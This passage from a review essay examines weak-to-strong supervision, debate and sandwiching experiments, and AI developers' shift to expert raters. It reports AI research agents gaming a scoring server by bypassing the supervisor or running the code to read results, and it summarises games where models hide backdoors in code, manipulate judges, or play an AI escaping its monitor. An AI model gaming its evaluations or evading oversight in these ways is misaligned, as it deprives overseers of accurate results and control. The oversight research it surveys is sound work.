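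But the supervisors in the two studies did different tasks. Tao and Li's supervisors chose between existing replies, so even a bad choice gave the student an ordinary chatbot reply to learn from. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, the supervisor wrote the answers that the student learned to imitate. Writing a good answer usually takes more ability than recognising one, so we should expect a supervisor's size to matter more when it writes answers than when it chooses between them.

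A model can get much worse by imitating a weaker model's answers. The main experiments used supervisors with 3 billion parameters and students with 7 or 8 billion. A student's score was how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to a reference model's. When the 7-billion-parameter student imitated ordinary answers from a supervisor that had received no preference training, its average score fell from 35.2 to 23.4.

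The study's own method raised the score to 52.7. It compares two versions of the supervisor, from before and after preference training, and writes each answer by favouring words to which the later version gives a much higher probability than the earlier one does. This exaggerates whatever the supervisor learned from preference training. However, the preferences came from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, about the same size as the students, so the method used more capable supervision than the supervisor's size suggests.

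Tao and Li's result is also weaker evidence than it appears. Only one of their four AI supervisors was smaller than the student, so the comparison mostly covers supervisors at least as capable as the student. The three smallest supervisors had also learned from the same crowdworkers' choices, and may have given feedback of similar quality despite their different sizes. In other runs, students with up to 13 billion parameters supervised by OPT-125M did at least as well as students trained on the crowdworkers' choices. This is better evidence that a small supervisor can be good enough, but it doesn't show how much a better one would have helped.

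Another of Tao and Li's tests suggests that the labeler's choices had a limited effect on the student's score. OPT-125M agreed with the crowdworkers on only 60.6% of pairs. When the student trained only on the pairs where they disagreed, with OPT-125M's choices as the labels, its score still rose by 1.79, compared with 2.61 for training on all the pairs. Tao and Li's explanation is that the crowdworkers were often wrong, since the scoring model rated OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of these disagreements.

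This can't explain most of the gain, because the replies OPT-125M chose from these pairs were slightly worse on average than those it rejected. A likelier cause is that the student first learned to imitate the chosen replies. It had no training in conversation, so imitating almost any sensible reply would have helped. If about 1.8 points of the gain came regardless of which supervisor chose the replies, only about 0.8 depended on the quality of the choices. The difference of 0.39 between the best and worst supervisors is nearly half of that 0.8.

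Tao and Li also argue that their findings challenge the pessimistic result of Burns and colleagues on raters' preferences, but the two measures are too different to support this. Burns and colleagues counted how many of the raters' individual choices a model could predict, while Tao and Li measured the average quality of a trained model's answers. A supervisor can get many close comparisons wrong and still improve the student's answers on average.

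I therefore expect a supervisor's ability to matter less when it chooses between answers than when it writes them, but neither study tests this directly. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tried Tao and Li's method, which raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 35.2 to 43.5. Each student had only one supervisor, so the comparison shows that a weaker model's choices can improve a stronger model, but not how the benefit changes with the gap in ability between them.

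### Getting more from the same supervisor

Burns and colleagues found that changing the training method could help as much as using a much better supervisor. Their most successful change rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. By the earlier calculation, the largest gap that meets the five-point standard would grow from under 7 points to nearly 25.

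The method slightly reduced performance when the gap between student and supervisor was small, where there was less reason for the student to depart from the supervisor's judgments. It also did little for students trained to imitate written answers. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, it recovered only about 2 of the 12 points that the 7-billion-parameter student had lost through imitation.

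For chess, the team put two models of intermediate size between the weakest model and the student, and each model trained the next larger one. This worked better than having the weakest model train the student directly, especially for the largest students, and supports the idea behind Christiano's proposal to build up an overseer gradually. In early experiments, though, the same approach helped only a little on the language tests and not at all in predicting raters' preferences.

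Training the student first on the conversations and answers, without the raters' choices, helped most in predicting raters' preferences, raising PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, it brought PGR to between 30% and 40%.

#### Automated research on the problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a much larger search for better methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and their best method reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost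 about $18,000.

At a PGR of 0.97, the student would meet the five-point standard at any gap that fits on a percentage scale. If that result held in general, developers would have little reason to pay for expert raters. Anthropic tested it in three other settings:

- On mathematics, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94.
- On programming, it reached 0.47, which was still about twice the human researchers' baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on programming worse.
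- On Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems that Anthropic uses to train its products, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only this one method there, with a simple way of scoring it.

The agents could also submit each idea to a server that calculated its PGR from the correct answers. Their search therefore depended on those answers, even though the student never trained on them. A developer whose model has surpassed every available rater can't choose a method this way. They would have to choose one on easier tasks and hope it still works, which the result on Claude Sonnet 4 gives reason to doubt.

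Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the student's most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student always give that answer. Another ran the programs that the student was supposed to assess and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The mathematics case shows in practice that PGR can be high even when the supervisor has contributed nothing.

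Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same project, that automating this kind of research is already practical. That seems fair for problems where a computer can calculate the score. In the project's experiments, the same weak labels gave a PGR of 0.23 with one method and 0.97 with another, so any measurement of the tolerable gap between supervisor and model depends on the training method as well as the supervisor.

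### Judges whose verdicts train nothing

Other experiments ask only whether a weaker model can reach the right verdict about a stronger one. They measure feedback quality across a known gap, without showing what a student would learn from the feedback. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied debates between AI models with a weaker model as the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, cite this work as evidence that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model. They point out that earlier studies of debate tried only a few models, and they compared a wider range in four games:

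- In Debate, the debaters have three rounds to persuade a judge who can't see the source material.
- In Mafia, a party game, five players try to work out which of the others is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a computer program and another inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from its developer and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

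Each model received separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, one rated 191 points higher wins 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%.

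#### From a better judge to a larger gap

Engels and colleagues then compared the ratings in each game with a measure of general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena. A model that is too weak to play gains nothing from a little more ability, and neither does one that already plays perfectly. Between these extremes, they treat the rating as a straight line:

overseer's rating = a + m × (overseer's general ability)

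opponent's rating = b + n × (opponent's general ability)

The slopes *m* and *n* are the amounts by which one extra point of general ability raises the overseer's and the opponent's ratings in the game. The chance of success stays the same only if the difference between these ratings does, so when the overseer gains one point of general ability, the opponent can gain *m/n* points. The tolerable gap, which is the opponent's general ability minus the overseer's, therefore changes by *m/n* − 1.

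The table shows what this means for an overseer that improves by 100 points. The ratios are examples, not measurements.

| *m/n* | How much the opponent can improve | Change in the tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 points | 100 points wider |
| 1 | 100 points | none |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 50 points narrower |

If ability helps a judge at all, a better judge can oversee a better model. But the gap between judge and model can grow only if ability helps judges more than it helps the models they oversee. Replacing amateurs with experts could therefore let a developer safely train a more capable model, but the experts might have to be closer to that model's level than the amateurs had to be to the level of theirs.

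The effect of general ability on success differed greatly between games. In Debate, judges with more general ability did better, but stronger debaters were no more successful than weaker ones in the range that Engels and colleagues tested. Within that range, widening the gap by making the debater stronger would therefore not have made oversight less likely to succeed. The pattern was similar on two other sets of debate questions, but on a third, general ability made little difference to either side's success.

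Backdoor Code had nearly the opposite pattern. General ability helped opponents a lot and inspectors very little, so the calculation implies that a better inspector would make almost no difference. But stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their hidden malfunctions worked. Working malfunctions from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker ones. A better inspector may therefore help more than the slopes imply when the opponent is already a competent programmer.

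Engels and colleagues estimate that if the opponent's general ability were 400 points above the overseer's, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. These estimates already assume that oversight is split into the best possible number of stages, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one and every stage must succeed.

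The 51.7% result for Debate is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. If all the errors were random, training on verdicts this accurate would take about 865 times as many labels as training on perfect ones. In the other games, guessing almost never wins, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Debate's.

The models in these games were dishonest because they were instructed to be. A model trained for a long time against a particular judge might become much better at misleading it, which would make the opponent's slope steeper. Chatbot Arena scores are also a doubtful measure of general ability, since they partly reflect what the site's visitors like.

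### How far a small model resembles a human rater

In most of these experiments, a better supervisor is a larger model, whereas a human expert differs from an amateur mainly in knowing the subject, not in being more intelligent. Burns and colleagues trained all their weak supervisors on correct answers to the task before having them label anything. These supervisors had limited ability but had been taught the task, while a typical amateur rater is an intelligent adult who hasn't been.

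Tao and Li's comparison of OPT-125M with GPT-4 comes closer to separating expertise from general ability. OPT-125M had been trained on the task, while GPT-4 was far more capable in general, and the student did slightly better with OPT-125M's choices. Specific training may therefore make up for a large difference in general ability, but OPT-125M had learned to predict what crowdworkers like, which is not the kind of knowledge that makes a pharmacist a good judge of medical answers.

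#### Whether the student can learn the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues warn that a student model may learn human errors more easily than a small model's errors. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though training rewarded them for matching the supervisor's labels. This seems encouraging for cases where the student is far more capable than its supervisor, but the reason may be that one AI model's odd mistakes are hard for another to reproduce. In initial tests with artificial supervisors, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, which supports this explanation.

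Common human misconceptions appear in language models' training text, so the PGR could be lower with amateur human raters than with a small model of the same accuracy.

The comparison could also be too pessimistic, because a person can say that they don't know, explain a verdict or notice that a question makes no sense, and very small models are bad at all of these. Most of the experiments in this section use the supervisor only as a source of labels, so they can't show how much these abilities would help.

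#### Whether the student has already seen the answers

The other main objection is that the student may have read the answers during its initial training. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's training text included simple science questions like those in SciQ. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out what the student had already learned. Some evidence supports this: on many of the language tests, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correct examples as after full training. Knowledge that no human has written down might be much harder to bring out.

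To test whether weak supervision can work when the student has never seen the answers, the team used AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, to supervise a newer vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so it can. This was a single demonstration, and recognising objects in pictures is very different from judging medical advice.

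The objection is most serious for models that know things no human does. It matters much less when amateurs rate a model that knows what a human expert knows, because that model has read what the experts wrote. A model that advises on medicines has learned from pharmacology textbooks, just as GPT-4 had learned from science questions. Experiments with weak models may therefore be a better guide to the value of expert raters today than to the supervision of models beyond all human experts, although Burns and colleagues designed them to study the latter. Human errors that are easy to learn are a problem in both cases. To find out how serious this problem is, Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those with small models.

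## Experiments in which non-experts supervise a more capable model

Several teams have tested how well people who don't know a subject can judge a more capable model when they get some help. If the help were good enough, developers could use non-experts in place of expert raters. Most of these experiments vary the help but keep the people and the model the same, so they change the quality of the feedback without changing the gap in ability between supervisor and model. Very few then train a model on the non-experts' judgments.

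### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to try Cotra's proposal. Each round of their full protocol ends when experts score a model that the non-experts are satisfied with. The researchers then revise the oversight method and start another round. They are looking for a method that non-experts could apply correctly on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

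The experiment itself was much simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, and an answer key replaced the experts. Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. One group worked on each of two sets:

- MMLU is a collection of exam questions, from school level to professional level. Many require specialist knowledge.
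- QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which is too short to read the story, while the model had the full text.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
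| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates from earlier work) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. With the model's help, individuals closed 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the estimated expert score on MMLU, and 63% of the gap on QuALITY. The expert score for MMLU is only a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

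The help also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. When the four participants pooled their answers, they reached the highest possible confidence on 84 questions and were wrong on about 16 of them. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, but people supervising a model on questions nobody could answer would not have that feedback.

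### Answering what they knew and accepting the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

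The message counts are weak evidence, because people ask more about harder questions. The scores fit the explanation well, though. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, an unaided score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, the same as its overall score, they would score 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

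The same calculation predicts 72% for QuALITY, about 5 points below the actual score, so participants must have done something more there. They reported asking the model for quotations and looking for them in the story. The number of messages on QuALITY was also not linked to accuracy.

The strategy of answering what you know and accepting the rest becomes less useful as the model improves:

advantage over the model alone = share of answers the person knows × (1 − model's accuracy)

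A person who knows 43% of the answers and accepts the model's answers to the rest scores 18 points higher than the model alone when the model is 57% accurate, 4 points higher when it is 90% accurate, and less than half a point higher when it is 99% accurate. These figures assume that people are never wrong about what they think they know. If they are wrong about 5% of it, overruling a model that is 99% accurate lowers the score to about 97%. On the questions they don't think they can answer, their feedback only repeats the model's answers, so training on it can't correct the model's mistakes there.

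### Two experiments on harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. The model got 75% of the questions right when asked directly, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always correct.

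In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% but stayed below the model's 75%.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, gives enough detail to see why. Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions right, but missed about 100 of the 576 that the model had answered correctly. They also caught fewer of the model's mistakes than the 72 correct answers suggest. In 20 cases the model gave a different answer during the conversation, and in 12 others the participant succeeded by accident or without learning anything useful from the model. Participants uncovered the error by questioning the model in only 40 cases, about a fifth of its mistakes.

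Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They did better than the other participants when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly different.

In the second experiment, participants had more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial opinion, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

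Participants were right 74% of the time without these suggestions and 73% of the time with them. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research. If everyone spent the recommended 20 minutes, the research took about 1,700 hours in total.

Researching a question made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant who found nothing to contradict a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Adding more raters would not remove this error, because they would all start from the same answer. GPT-4's suggestions may have been too poor to help. Specialists who reviewed the questions it got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

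Recchia and colleagues say that these results count against two simple kinds of help, not against assistance in general. But the results fit a wider pattern found in a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. Across the review's 106 experiments, people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was the better one, adding a person usually lowered its score.

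### What happens to a skilled person's advantage

Bowman and colleagues originally had five participants for each set of questions, but they left one person in each group out of the results for doing too well without help. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model. Excluding them was reasonable, because sandwiching needs participants who are less capable than the model, but it also removed the only skilled people in the experiment. Their unaided scores were about 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on QuALITY than the other participants' average with the model's help, so in this small sample, assistance did not make up for a lack of skill.

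Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the 48 questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, almost the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied far more. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 for those who saw GPT-4's answers without the suggested research questions. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%.

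Seeing the model's answer first seems to have moved everyone's accuracy closer to the model's. If people were answering independently with 74% accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The actual standard deviation was 4 points, which suggests that they were largely giving the same answers. This probably helped weak researchers and removed the advantage of strong ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the ten people were not part of the random assignment.

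Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that teams of people and AI do worse when the AI gives its answer before the person has tried the problem. If the effect is real, a developer may gain little by paying for experts and showing them the model's verdict first.

Recchia and colleagues also checked whether participants with medical, legal or constructed-language experience gave better answers, and found no reliable effect. This is the closest any of these experiments came to comparing assisted experts with assisted amateurs, but the test was weak because it measured the effect of each kind of experience across all the questions. A nurse's advantage on the surgery questions would have been hard to detect among the questions on law and Lojban.

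### Debates with human judges

A model's answer may be easier to judge if another model is trying to show what is wrong with it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with people in place of the models. Debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who hadn't read the story, saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

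In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI models as the debaters. Human judges who hadn't read the text were 88% accurate with the help of a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a stronger model acted as a lone consultant, arguing without an opponent. Whether a wider gap in ability between supervisor and model does harm may therefore depend on whether the model has an equally capable opponent.

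The judges in both studies did not have access to the story, but they could understand any sentence in it, so one genuine quotation could settle a question for them. An amateur judging medical advice, by contrast, lacks the background to know what a quotation from a pharmacology textbook implies.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and non-experts chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

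Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. The improvement was statistically significant, but the number of judges (only about 90, inferred from the percentages) is too small to be sure that 57.6% is better than chance. If the remaining errors were random, a developer would need about 43 times as many of these verdicts as error-free ones. Groups of judges who weighted their votes by confidence did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, which reduces the multiple to about 11.

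Even after reading a debate, people were much less accurate than the models. GPT-5.2, which Carro and colleagues also tested as a judge, chose the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit to people carries over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. A reward model has to generalise from the cases its raters saw, so a benefit limited to the debated question would be much less useful in training.

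*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a better result, with human judges reaching 70.1% accuracy on disputed factual claims. AI judges that role-played particular people reached 78.5%.

#### Tactics that work for either side

Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side argues manipulatively. Two models accused different suspects in a detective story, and 369 people who hadn't read the story each judged one debate. In most debates, one side used one of four tactics: repeating an early framing of the case, making its arguments longer, committing logical fallacies, or using professional-sounding jargon.

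Together, the tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. They worked for both the true accusation and the false one. The study was too small to show an effect for any one tactic, and the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

A shift of this size matters most for a judge near the 50% threshold. A judge who sides with the honest debater 55% of the time in a fair debate would do so only about 46% of the time if only the dishonest debater used such tactics, and training on those verdicts would reward deception. If both debaters learned the tactics, the effects might largely cancel out.

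Liu and colleagues asked judges about their education and debating experience, but recruited them without regard to either. Carro and colleagues recruited only non-experts. Neither trial can therefore show how much better an expert would judge the same debates. The best evidence on judges of different ability comes from Engels and colleagues' games between AI models, in which more capable judges did better.

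Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time. A developer's realistic alternative is to show raters the model's own best answer, which is usually correct if the model is good. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten this alternative with a leading model.

### Critiques and evidence instead of verdicts

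A model can also help reviewers by listing possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found more bugs than people paid to review code, but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

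The human reviewer's main contribution was therefore to reject bad criticism, which takes some knowledge of code. An amateur who couldn't tell a real bug from an invented one might pass both on, making the feedback no better than the critic's. The study varied the help reviewers received, not their skill, so it is better evidence that critiques can improve a competent rater's reviews than that they can substitute for competence.

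*Human-AI Complementarity* found that raters checking facts relied too much on an assistant that displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and the evidence led to more appropriate trust. This may be why participants who read arguments for both answers did better than others when GPT-3.5 was wrong, since they had also seen a case against the wrong answer.

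Human raters also don't have to judge every output. The same research found that combining AI and human ratings based on the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone. A developer could send the few uncertain cases to experts, but this wouldn't catch cases where the AI rater is confidently wrong.

### Specifying software through small choices

A person who can't judge a finished program may still know what they want from it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that asks about these wishes before the model does the work. The user starts with a short request, such as a website for sharing recipes. The system then:

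1. divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions;
2. asks about one decision at a time, mostly by having the user choose or rank options, and accepts "don't care" and "don't know" as answers;
3. summarises the user's preferences and adjusts the remaining questions to fit them;
4. writes a requirements document for a coding model to follow.

The researchers compared each document with a target document that described what the user was supposed to want. The table shows the share of the target's requirements that each method met.

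| Model writing the document | No questions asked | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative rise from 36% with ordinary conversation to 55%. For Gemini, ordinary conversation had done worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the relative improvement was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and only 4% for Claude.

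Zhou and colleagues describe their study as a sandwiching experiment, but people had only a small part in it. In the main tests, the AI model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and a Qwen model played the expert evaluator. AI models also wrote the target documents and the scoring criteria. One hired non-expert used the system on ten projects, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions.

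Human annotators judged almost all the scoring criteria reasonable. They also answered a sample of the system's questions as the user would, and agreed with one another 72% of the time. The simulated user matched the answers they agreed on 68% of the time. Human judges scored some of the finished websites, but no human expert took the evaluator's role in the main comparison.

The simulated user could also consult the whole target document, whereas a real amateur may have no opinion on how often a site should back up its data, or may want something unsafe. The experiment therefore tests how well a system can draw out wishes a user already has. It provides little evidence on whether an amateur can recognise a bad answer, which is the harder part of supervising a more capable model.

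Unlike most of the work in this section, this study also trained the question-asking model on the feedback, rewarding it when the simulated user said "don't care" less often. With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 61.6% to 62.9%. Adding rewards from an evaluator that compared the results with the target raised it to 65.9%. Most of the gain came from the evaluator's feedback, but an evaluator that can see the target is more reliable than any human expert would be.

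### Objections to sandwiching

The protocol ends with a check by experts, which addresses the criticism that people will reward whatever looks good. If the non-experts' method only makes answers more convincing, it should fail this check, as long as the experts can see the flaw.

However, the non-experts also decide when to stop, and they stop when they are satisfied. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more satisfied with wrong answers as they did more research, and participants in Wen and colleagues' study were fooled by programs they were actively testing. Researchers can detect this failure through the experts' check, but a developer who later uses the method without experts would get no warning.

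The test is also of little value if the experts' knowledge gets into the supervision, so the protocol bars the non-experts from using it. The model was trained on a great deal of expert writing, but that doesn't break the rule, because the purpose is to find out whether non-experts can draw out the model's knowledge. A more serious problem is that each time the researchers revise their method after seeing the experts' scores, they fit it more closely to those experts and that task. Bowman and colleagues sensibly address this by requiring that the method eventually work at the first attempt on a wide range of tasks. Their own experiment didn't meet that standard, since participants saw the correct answers as they went along. They planned to have people practise on a different task in future work.

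The hardest objection to answer is that a method may work when the model is only slightly more capable than its raters, but fail when a much more capable model tries to manipulate them. Cotra calls for an argument that the method would still work with a model 10 or 100 times bigger. This addresses the size of the capability gap, but doesn't settle whether the method would work if the model's behaviour also changed.

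Bowman and colleagues reply, in part, that debate gives the judge realistic practice against deception even when the model is normally helpful, because one side has to defend the wrong answer as well as it can. Liu and colleagues' results show that such tests can reveal weaknesses at today's gaps in capability between judges and models. But a model told to argue a false case has not learned, over thousands of training steps, what a particular group of raters will believe.

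The successes so far may also depend on faults that a manipulative model wouldn't have. Many of the people who caught GPT-3.5's errors did so because it contradicted itself when asked the same thing in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that this would not work on a competent deceiver or a model that is consistently wrong. An expert could still catch such a model by comparing its claims with what they already know.

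## What AI developers do about rater expertise

Between 2020 and 2026, AI developers went from hiring raters who could read carefully and write well to hiring doctors, lawyers and bankers. Over the same years, training methods changed and models became far more capable, so the effect of feedback quality is hard to separate from the effect of the gap in ability between models and their raters. This history is therefore better evidence of what developers believe about expertise than of how expertise affects training.

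### Raters chosen for agreement or good writing

In an early attempt to train a summariser on human choices, in 2019, the raters preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the model learned to copy, as the theory of systematic error would predict. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the results were good by the raters' standard but fairly poor by the researchers'.

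For a project at OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues hired freelancers and supervised them closely, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback, answering questions in a shared chat room, and dismissing the worst performers. They also used only posts from Reddit forums that the general public could understand. On one set of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

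Much of the remaining disagreement looks like random error. Taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone's errors were independent, researchers who were right 84% of the time would agree with each other on 73% of pairs, and raters who were right 82% of the time would match a researcher on 72% of pairs individually and 78% by majority vote. OpenAI usually collected only one opinion per pair so that it could cover more pairs, which makes sense if errors are random. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Mistakes that raters and researchers shared cannot be detected from any of these figures.

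For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates partly on how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. They also tested whether candidates noticed sensitive content and could respond to it with care. None of the tests measured knowledge of a subject such as medicine or law. A pharmacist who correctly rejected an answer that the researchers liked would have scored lower. The screened contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and a separate group hired without screening agreed on 77%, so the screening didn't produce more consistent raters.

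The instructions also limited how much the contractors could use their knowledge. While producing the training data, they had to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and this order was reversed only for the final evaluation. A contractor who noticed a false statement might therefore still have chosen the answer that contained it.

For Anthropic's first assistant, Bai and colleagues (2022) selected crowdworkers by checking samples of their writing instead of their ratings, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. Their paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If the researchers at both companies were equally reliable and all errors were random, one label from OpenAI's summary raters was about as informative as four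 from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Part of that difference probably comes from the task, since open-ended conversations are harder to compare than short summaries.

Bai and colleagues did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and found that raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Clicking the link would have exposed the fault, so these errors came from a lack of effort, not a lack of expertise, but they still end up in the training data. The team also tried a broader, international pool of crowdworkers and thought their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic comparison.

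Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers had high scores, a possible sign of what happens as models improve. They suggest that telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, although the reward model had also seen fewer such pairs. They advised collecting human feedback on tasks that are as intuitive and familiar as possible, which rules out much of what developers now want models to do.

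### The move to specialists

Training on general ratings made chatbots good at sounding intelligent, but not reliable enough to be very useful, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about the people who now train models. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test the code. For work that a computer can't test, such as financial analysis or advertising copy, AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed standards.

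In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI abruptly shifted from generalists toward specialists. It dismissed at least 500 generalists who trained its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which relied on reporting by Business Insider. They were about a third of a team of 1,500, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. xAI announced that it would increase its specialist team tenfold, in fields including medicine and finance. In its post, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), xAI said that specialists were "adding huge value" but gave no figures to support this.

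By March 2026, xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). In June it paused specialist hiring. Anonymous sources in Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* called the pause temporary and attributed it at least partly to an overloaded human resources department. The same article says xAI wanted Grok to appeal to Wall Street firms before its parent company, SpaceX, sold shares to the public.

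xAI may therefore have hired bankers partly to win banks as customers. The decision doesn't show that generalists' feedback had stopped improving Grok, and the pause doesn't show that specialists' feedback had.

### What experts' pay can reveal

Other developers mostly hire raters through outside firms. One of the largest is Mercor, which took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026), Gold cites an analyst's estimate that the whole industry is worth at least $17 billion.

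Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business press, collected hourly rates from Mercor's own pages:

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Average AI trainer, all companies | $31 |
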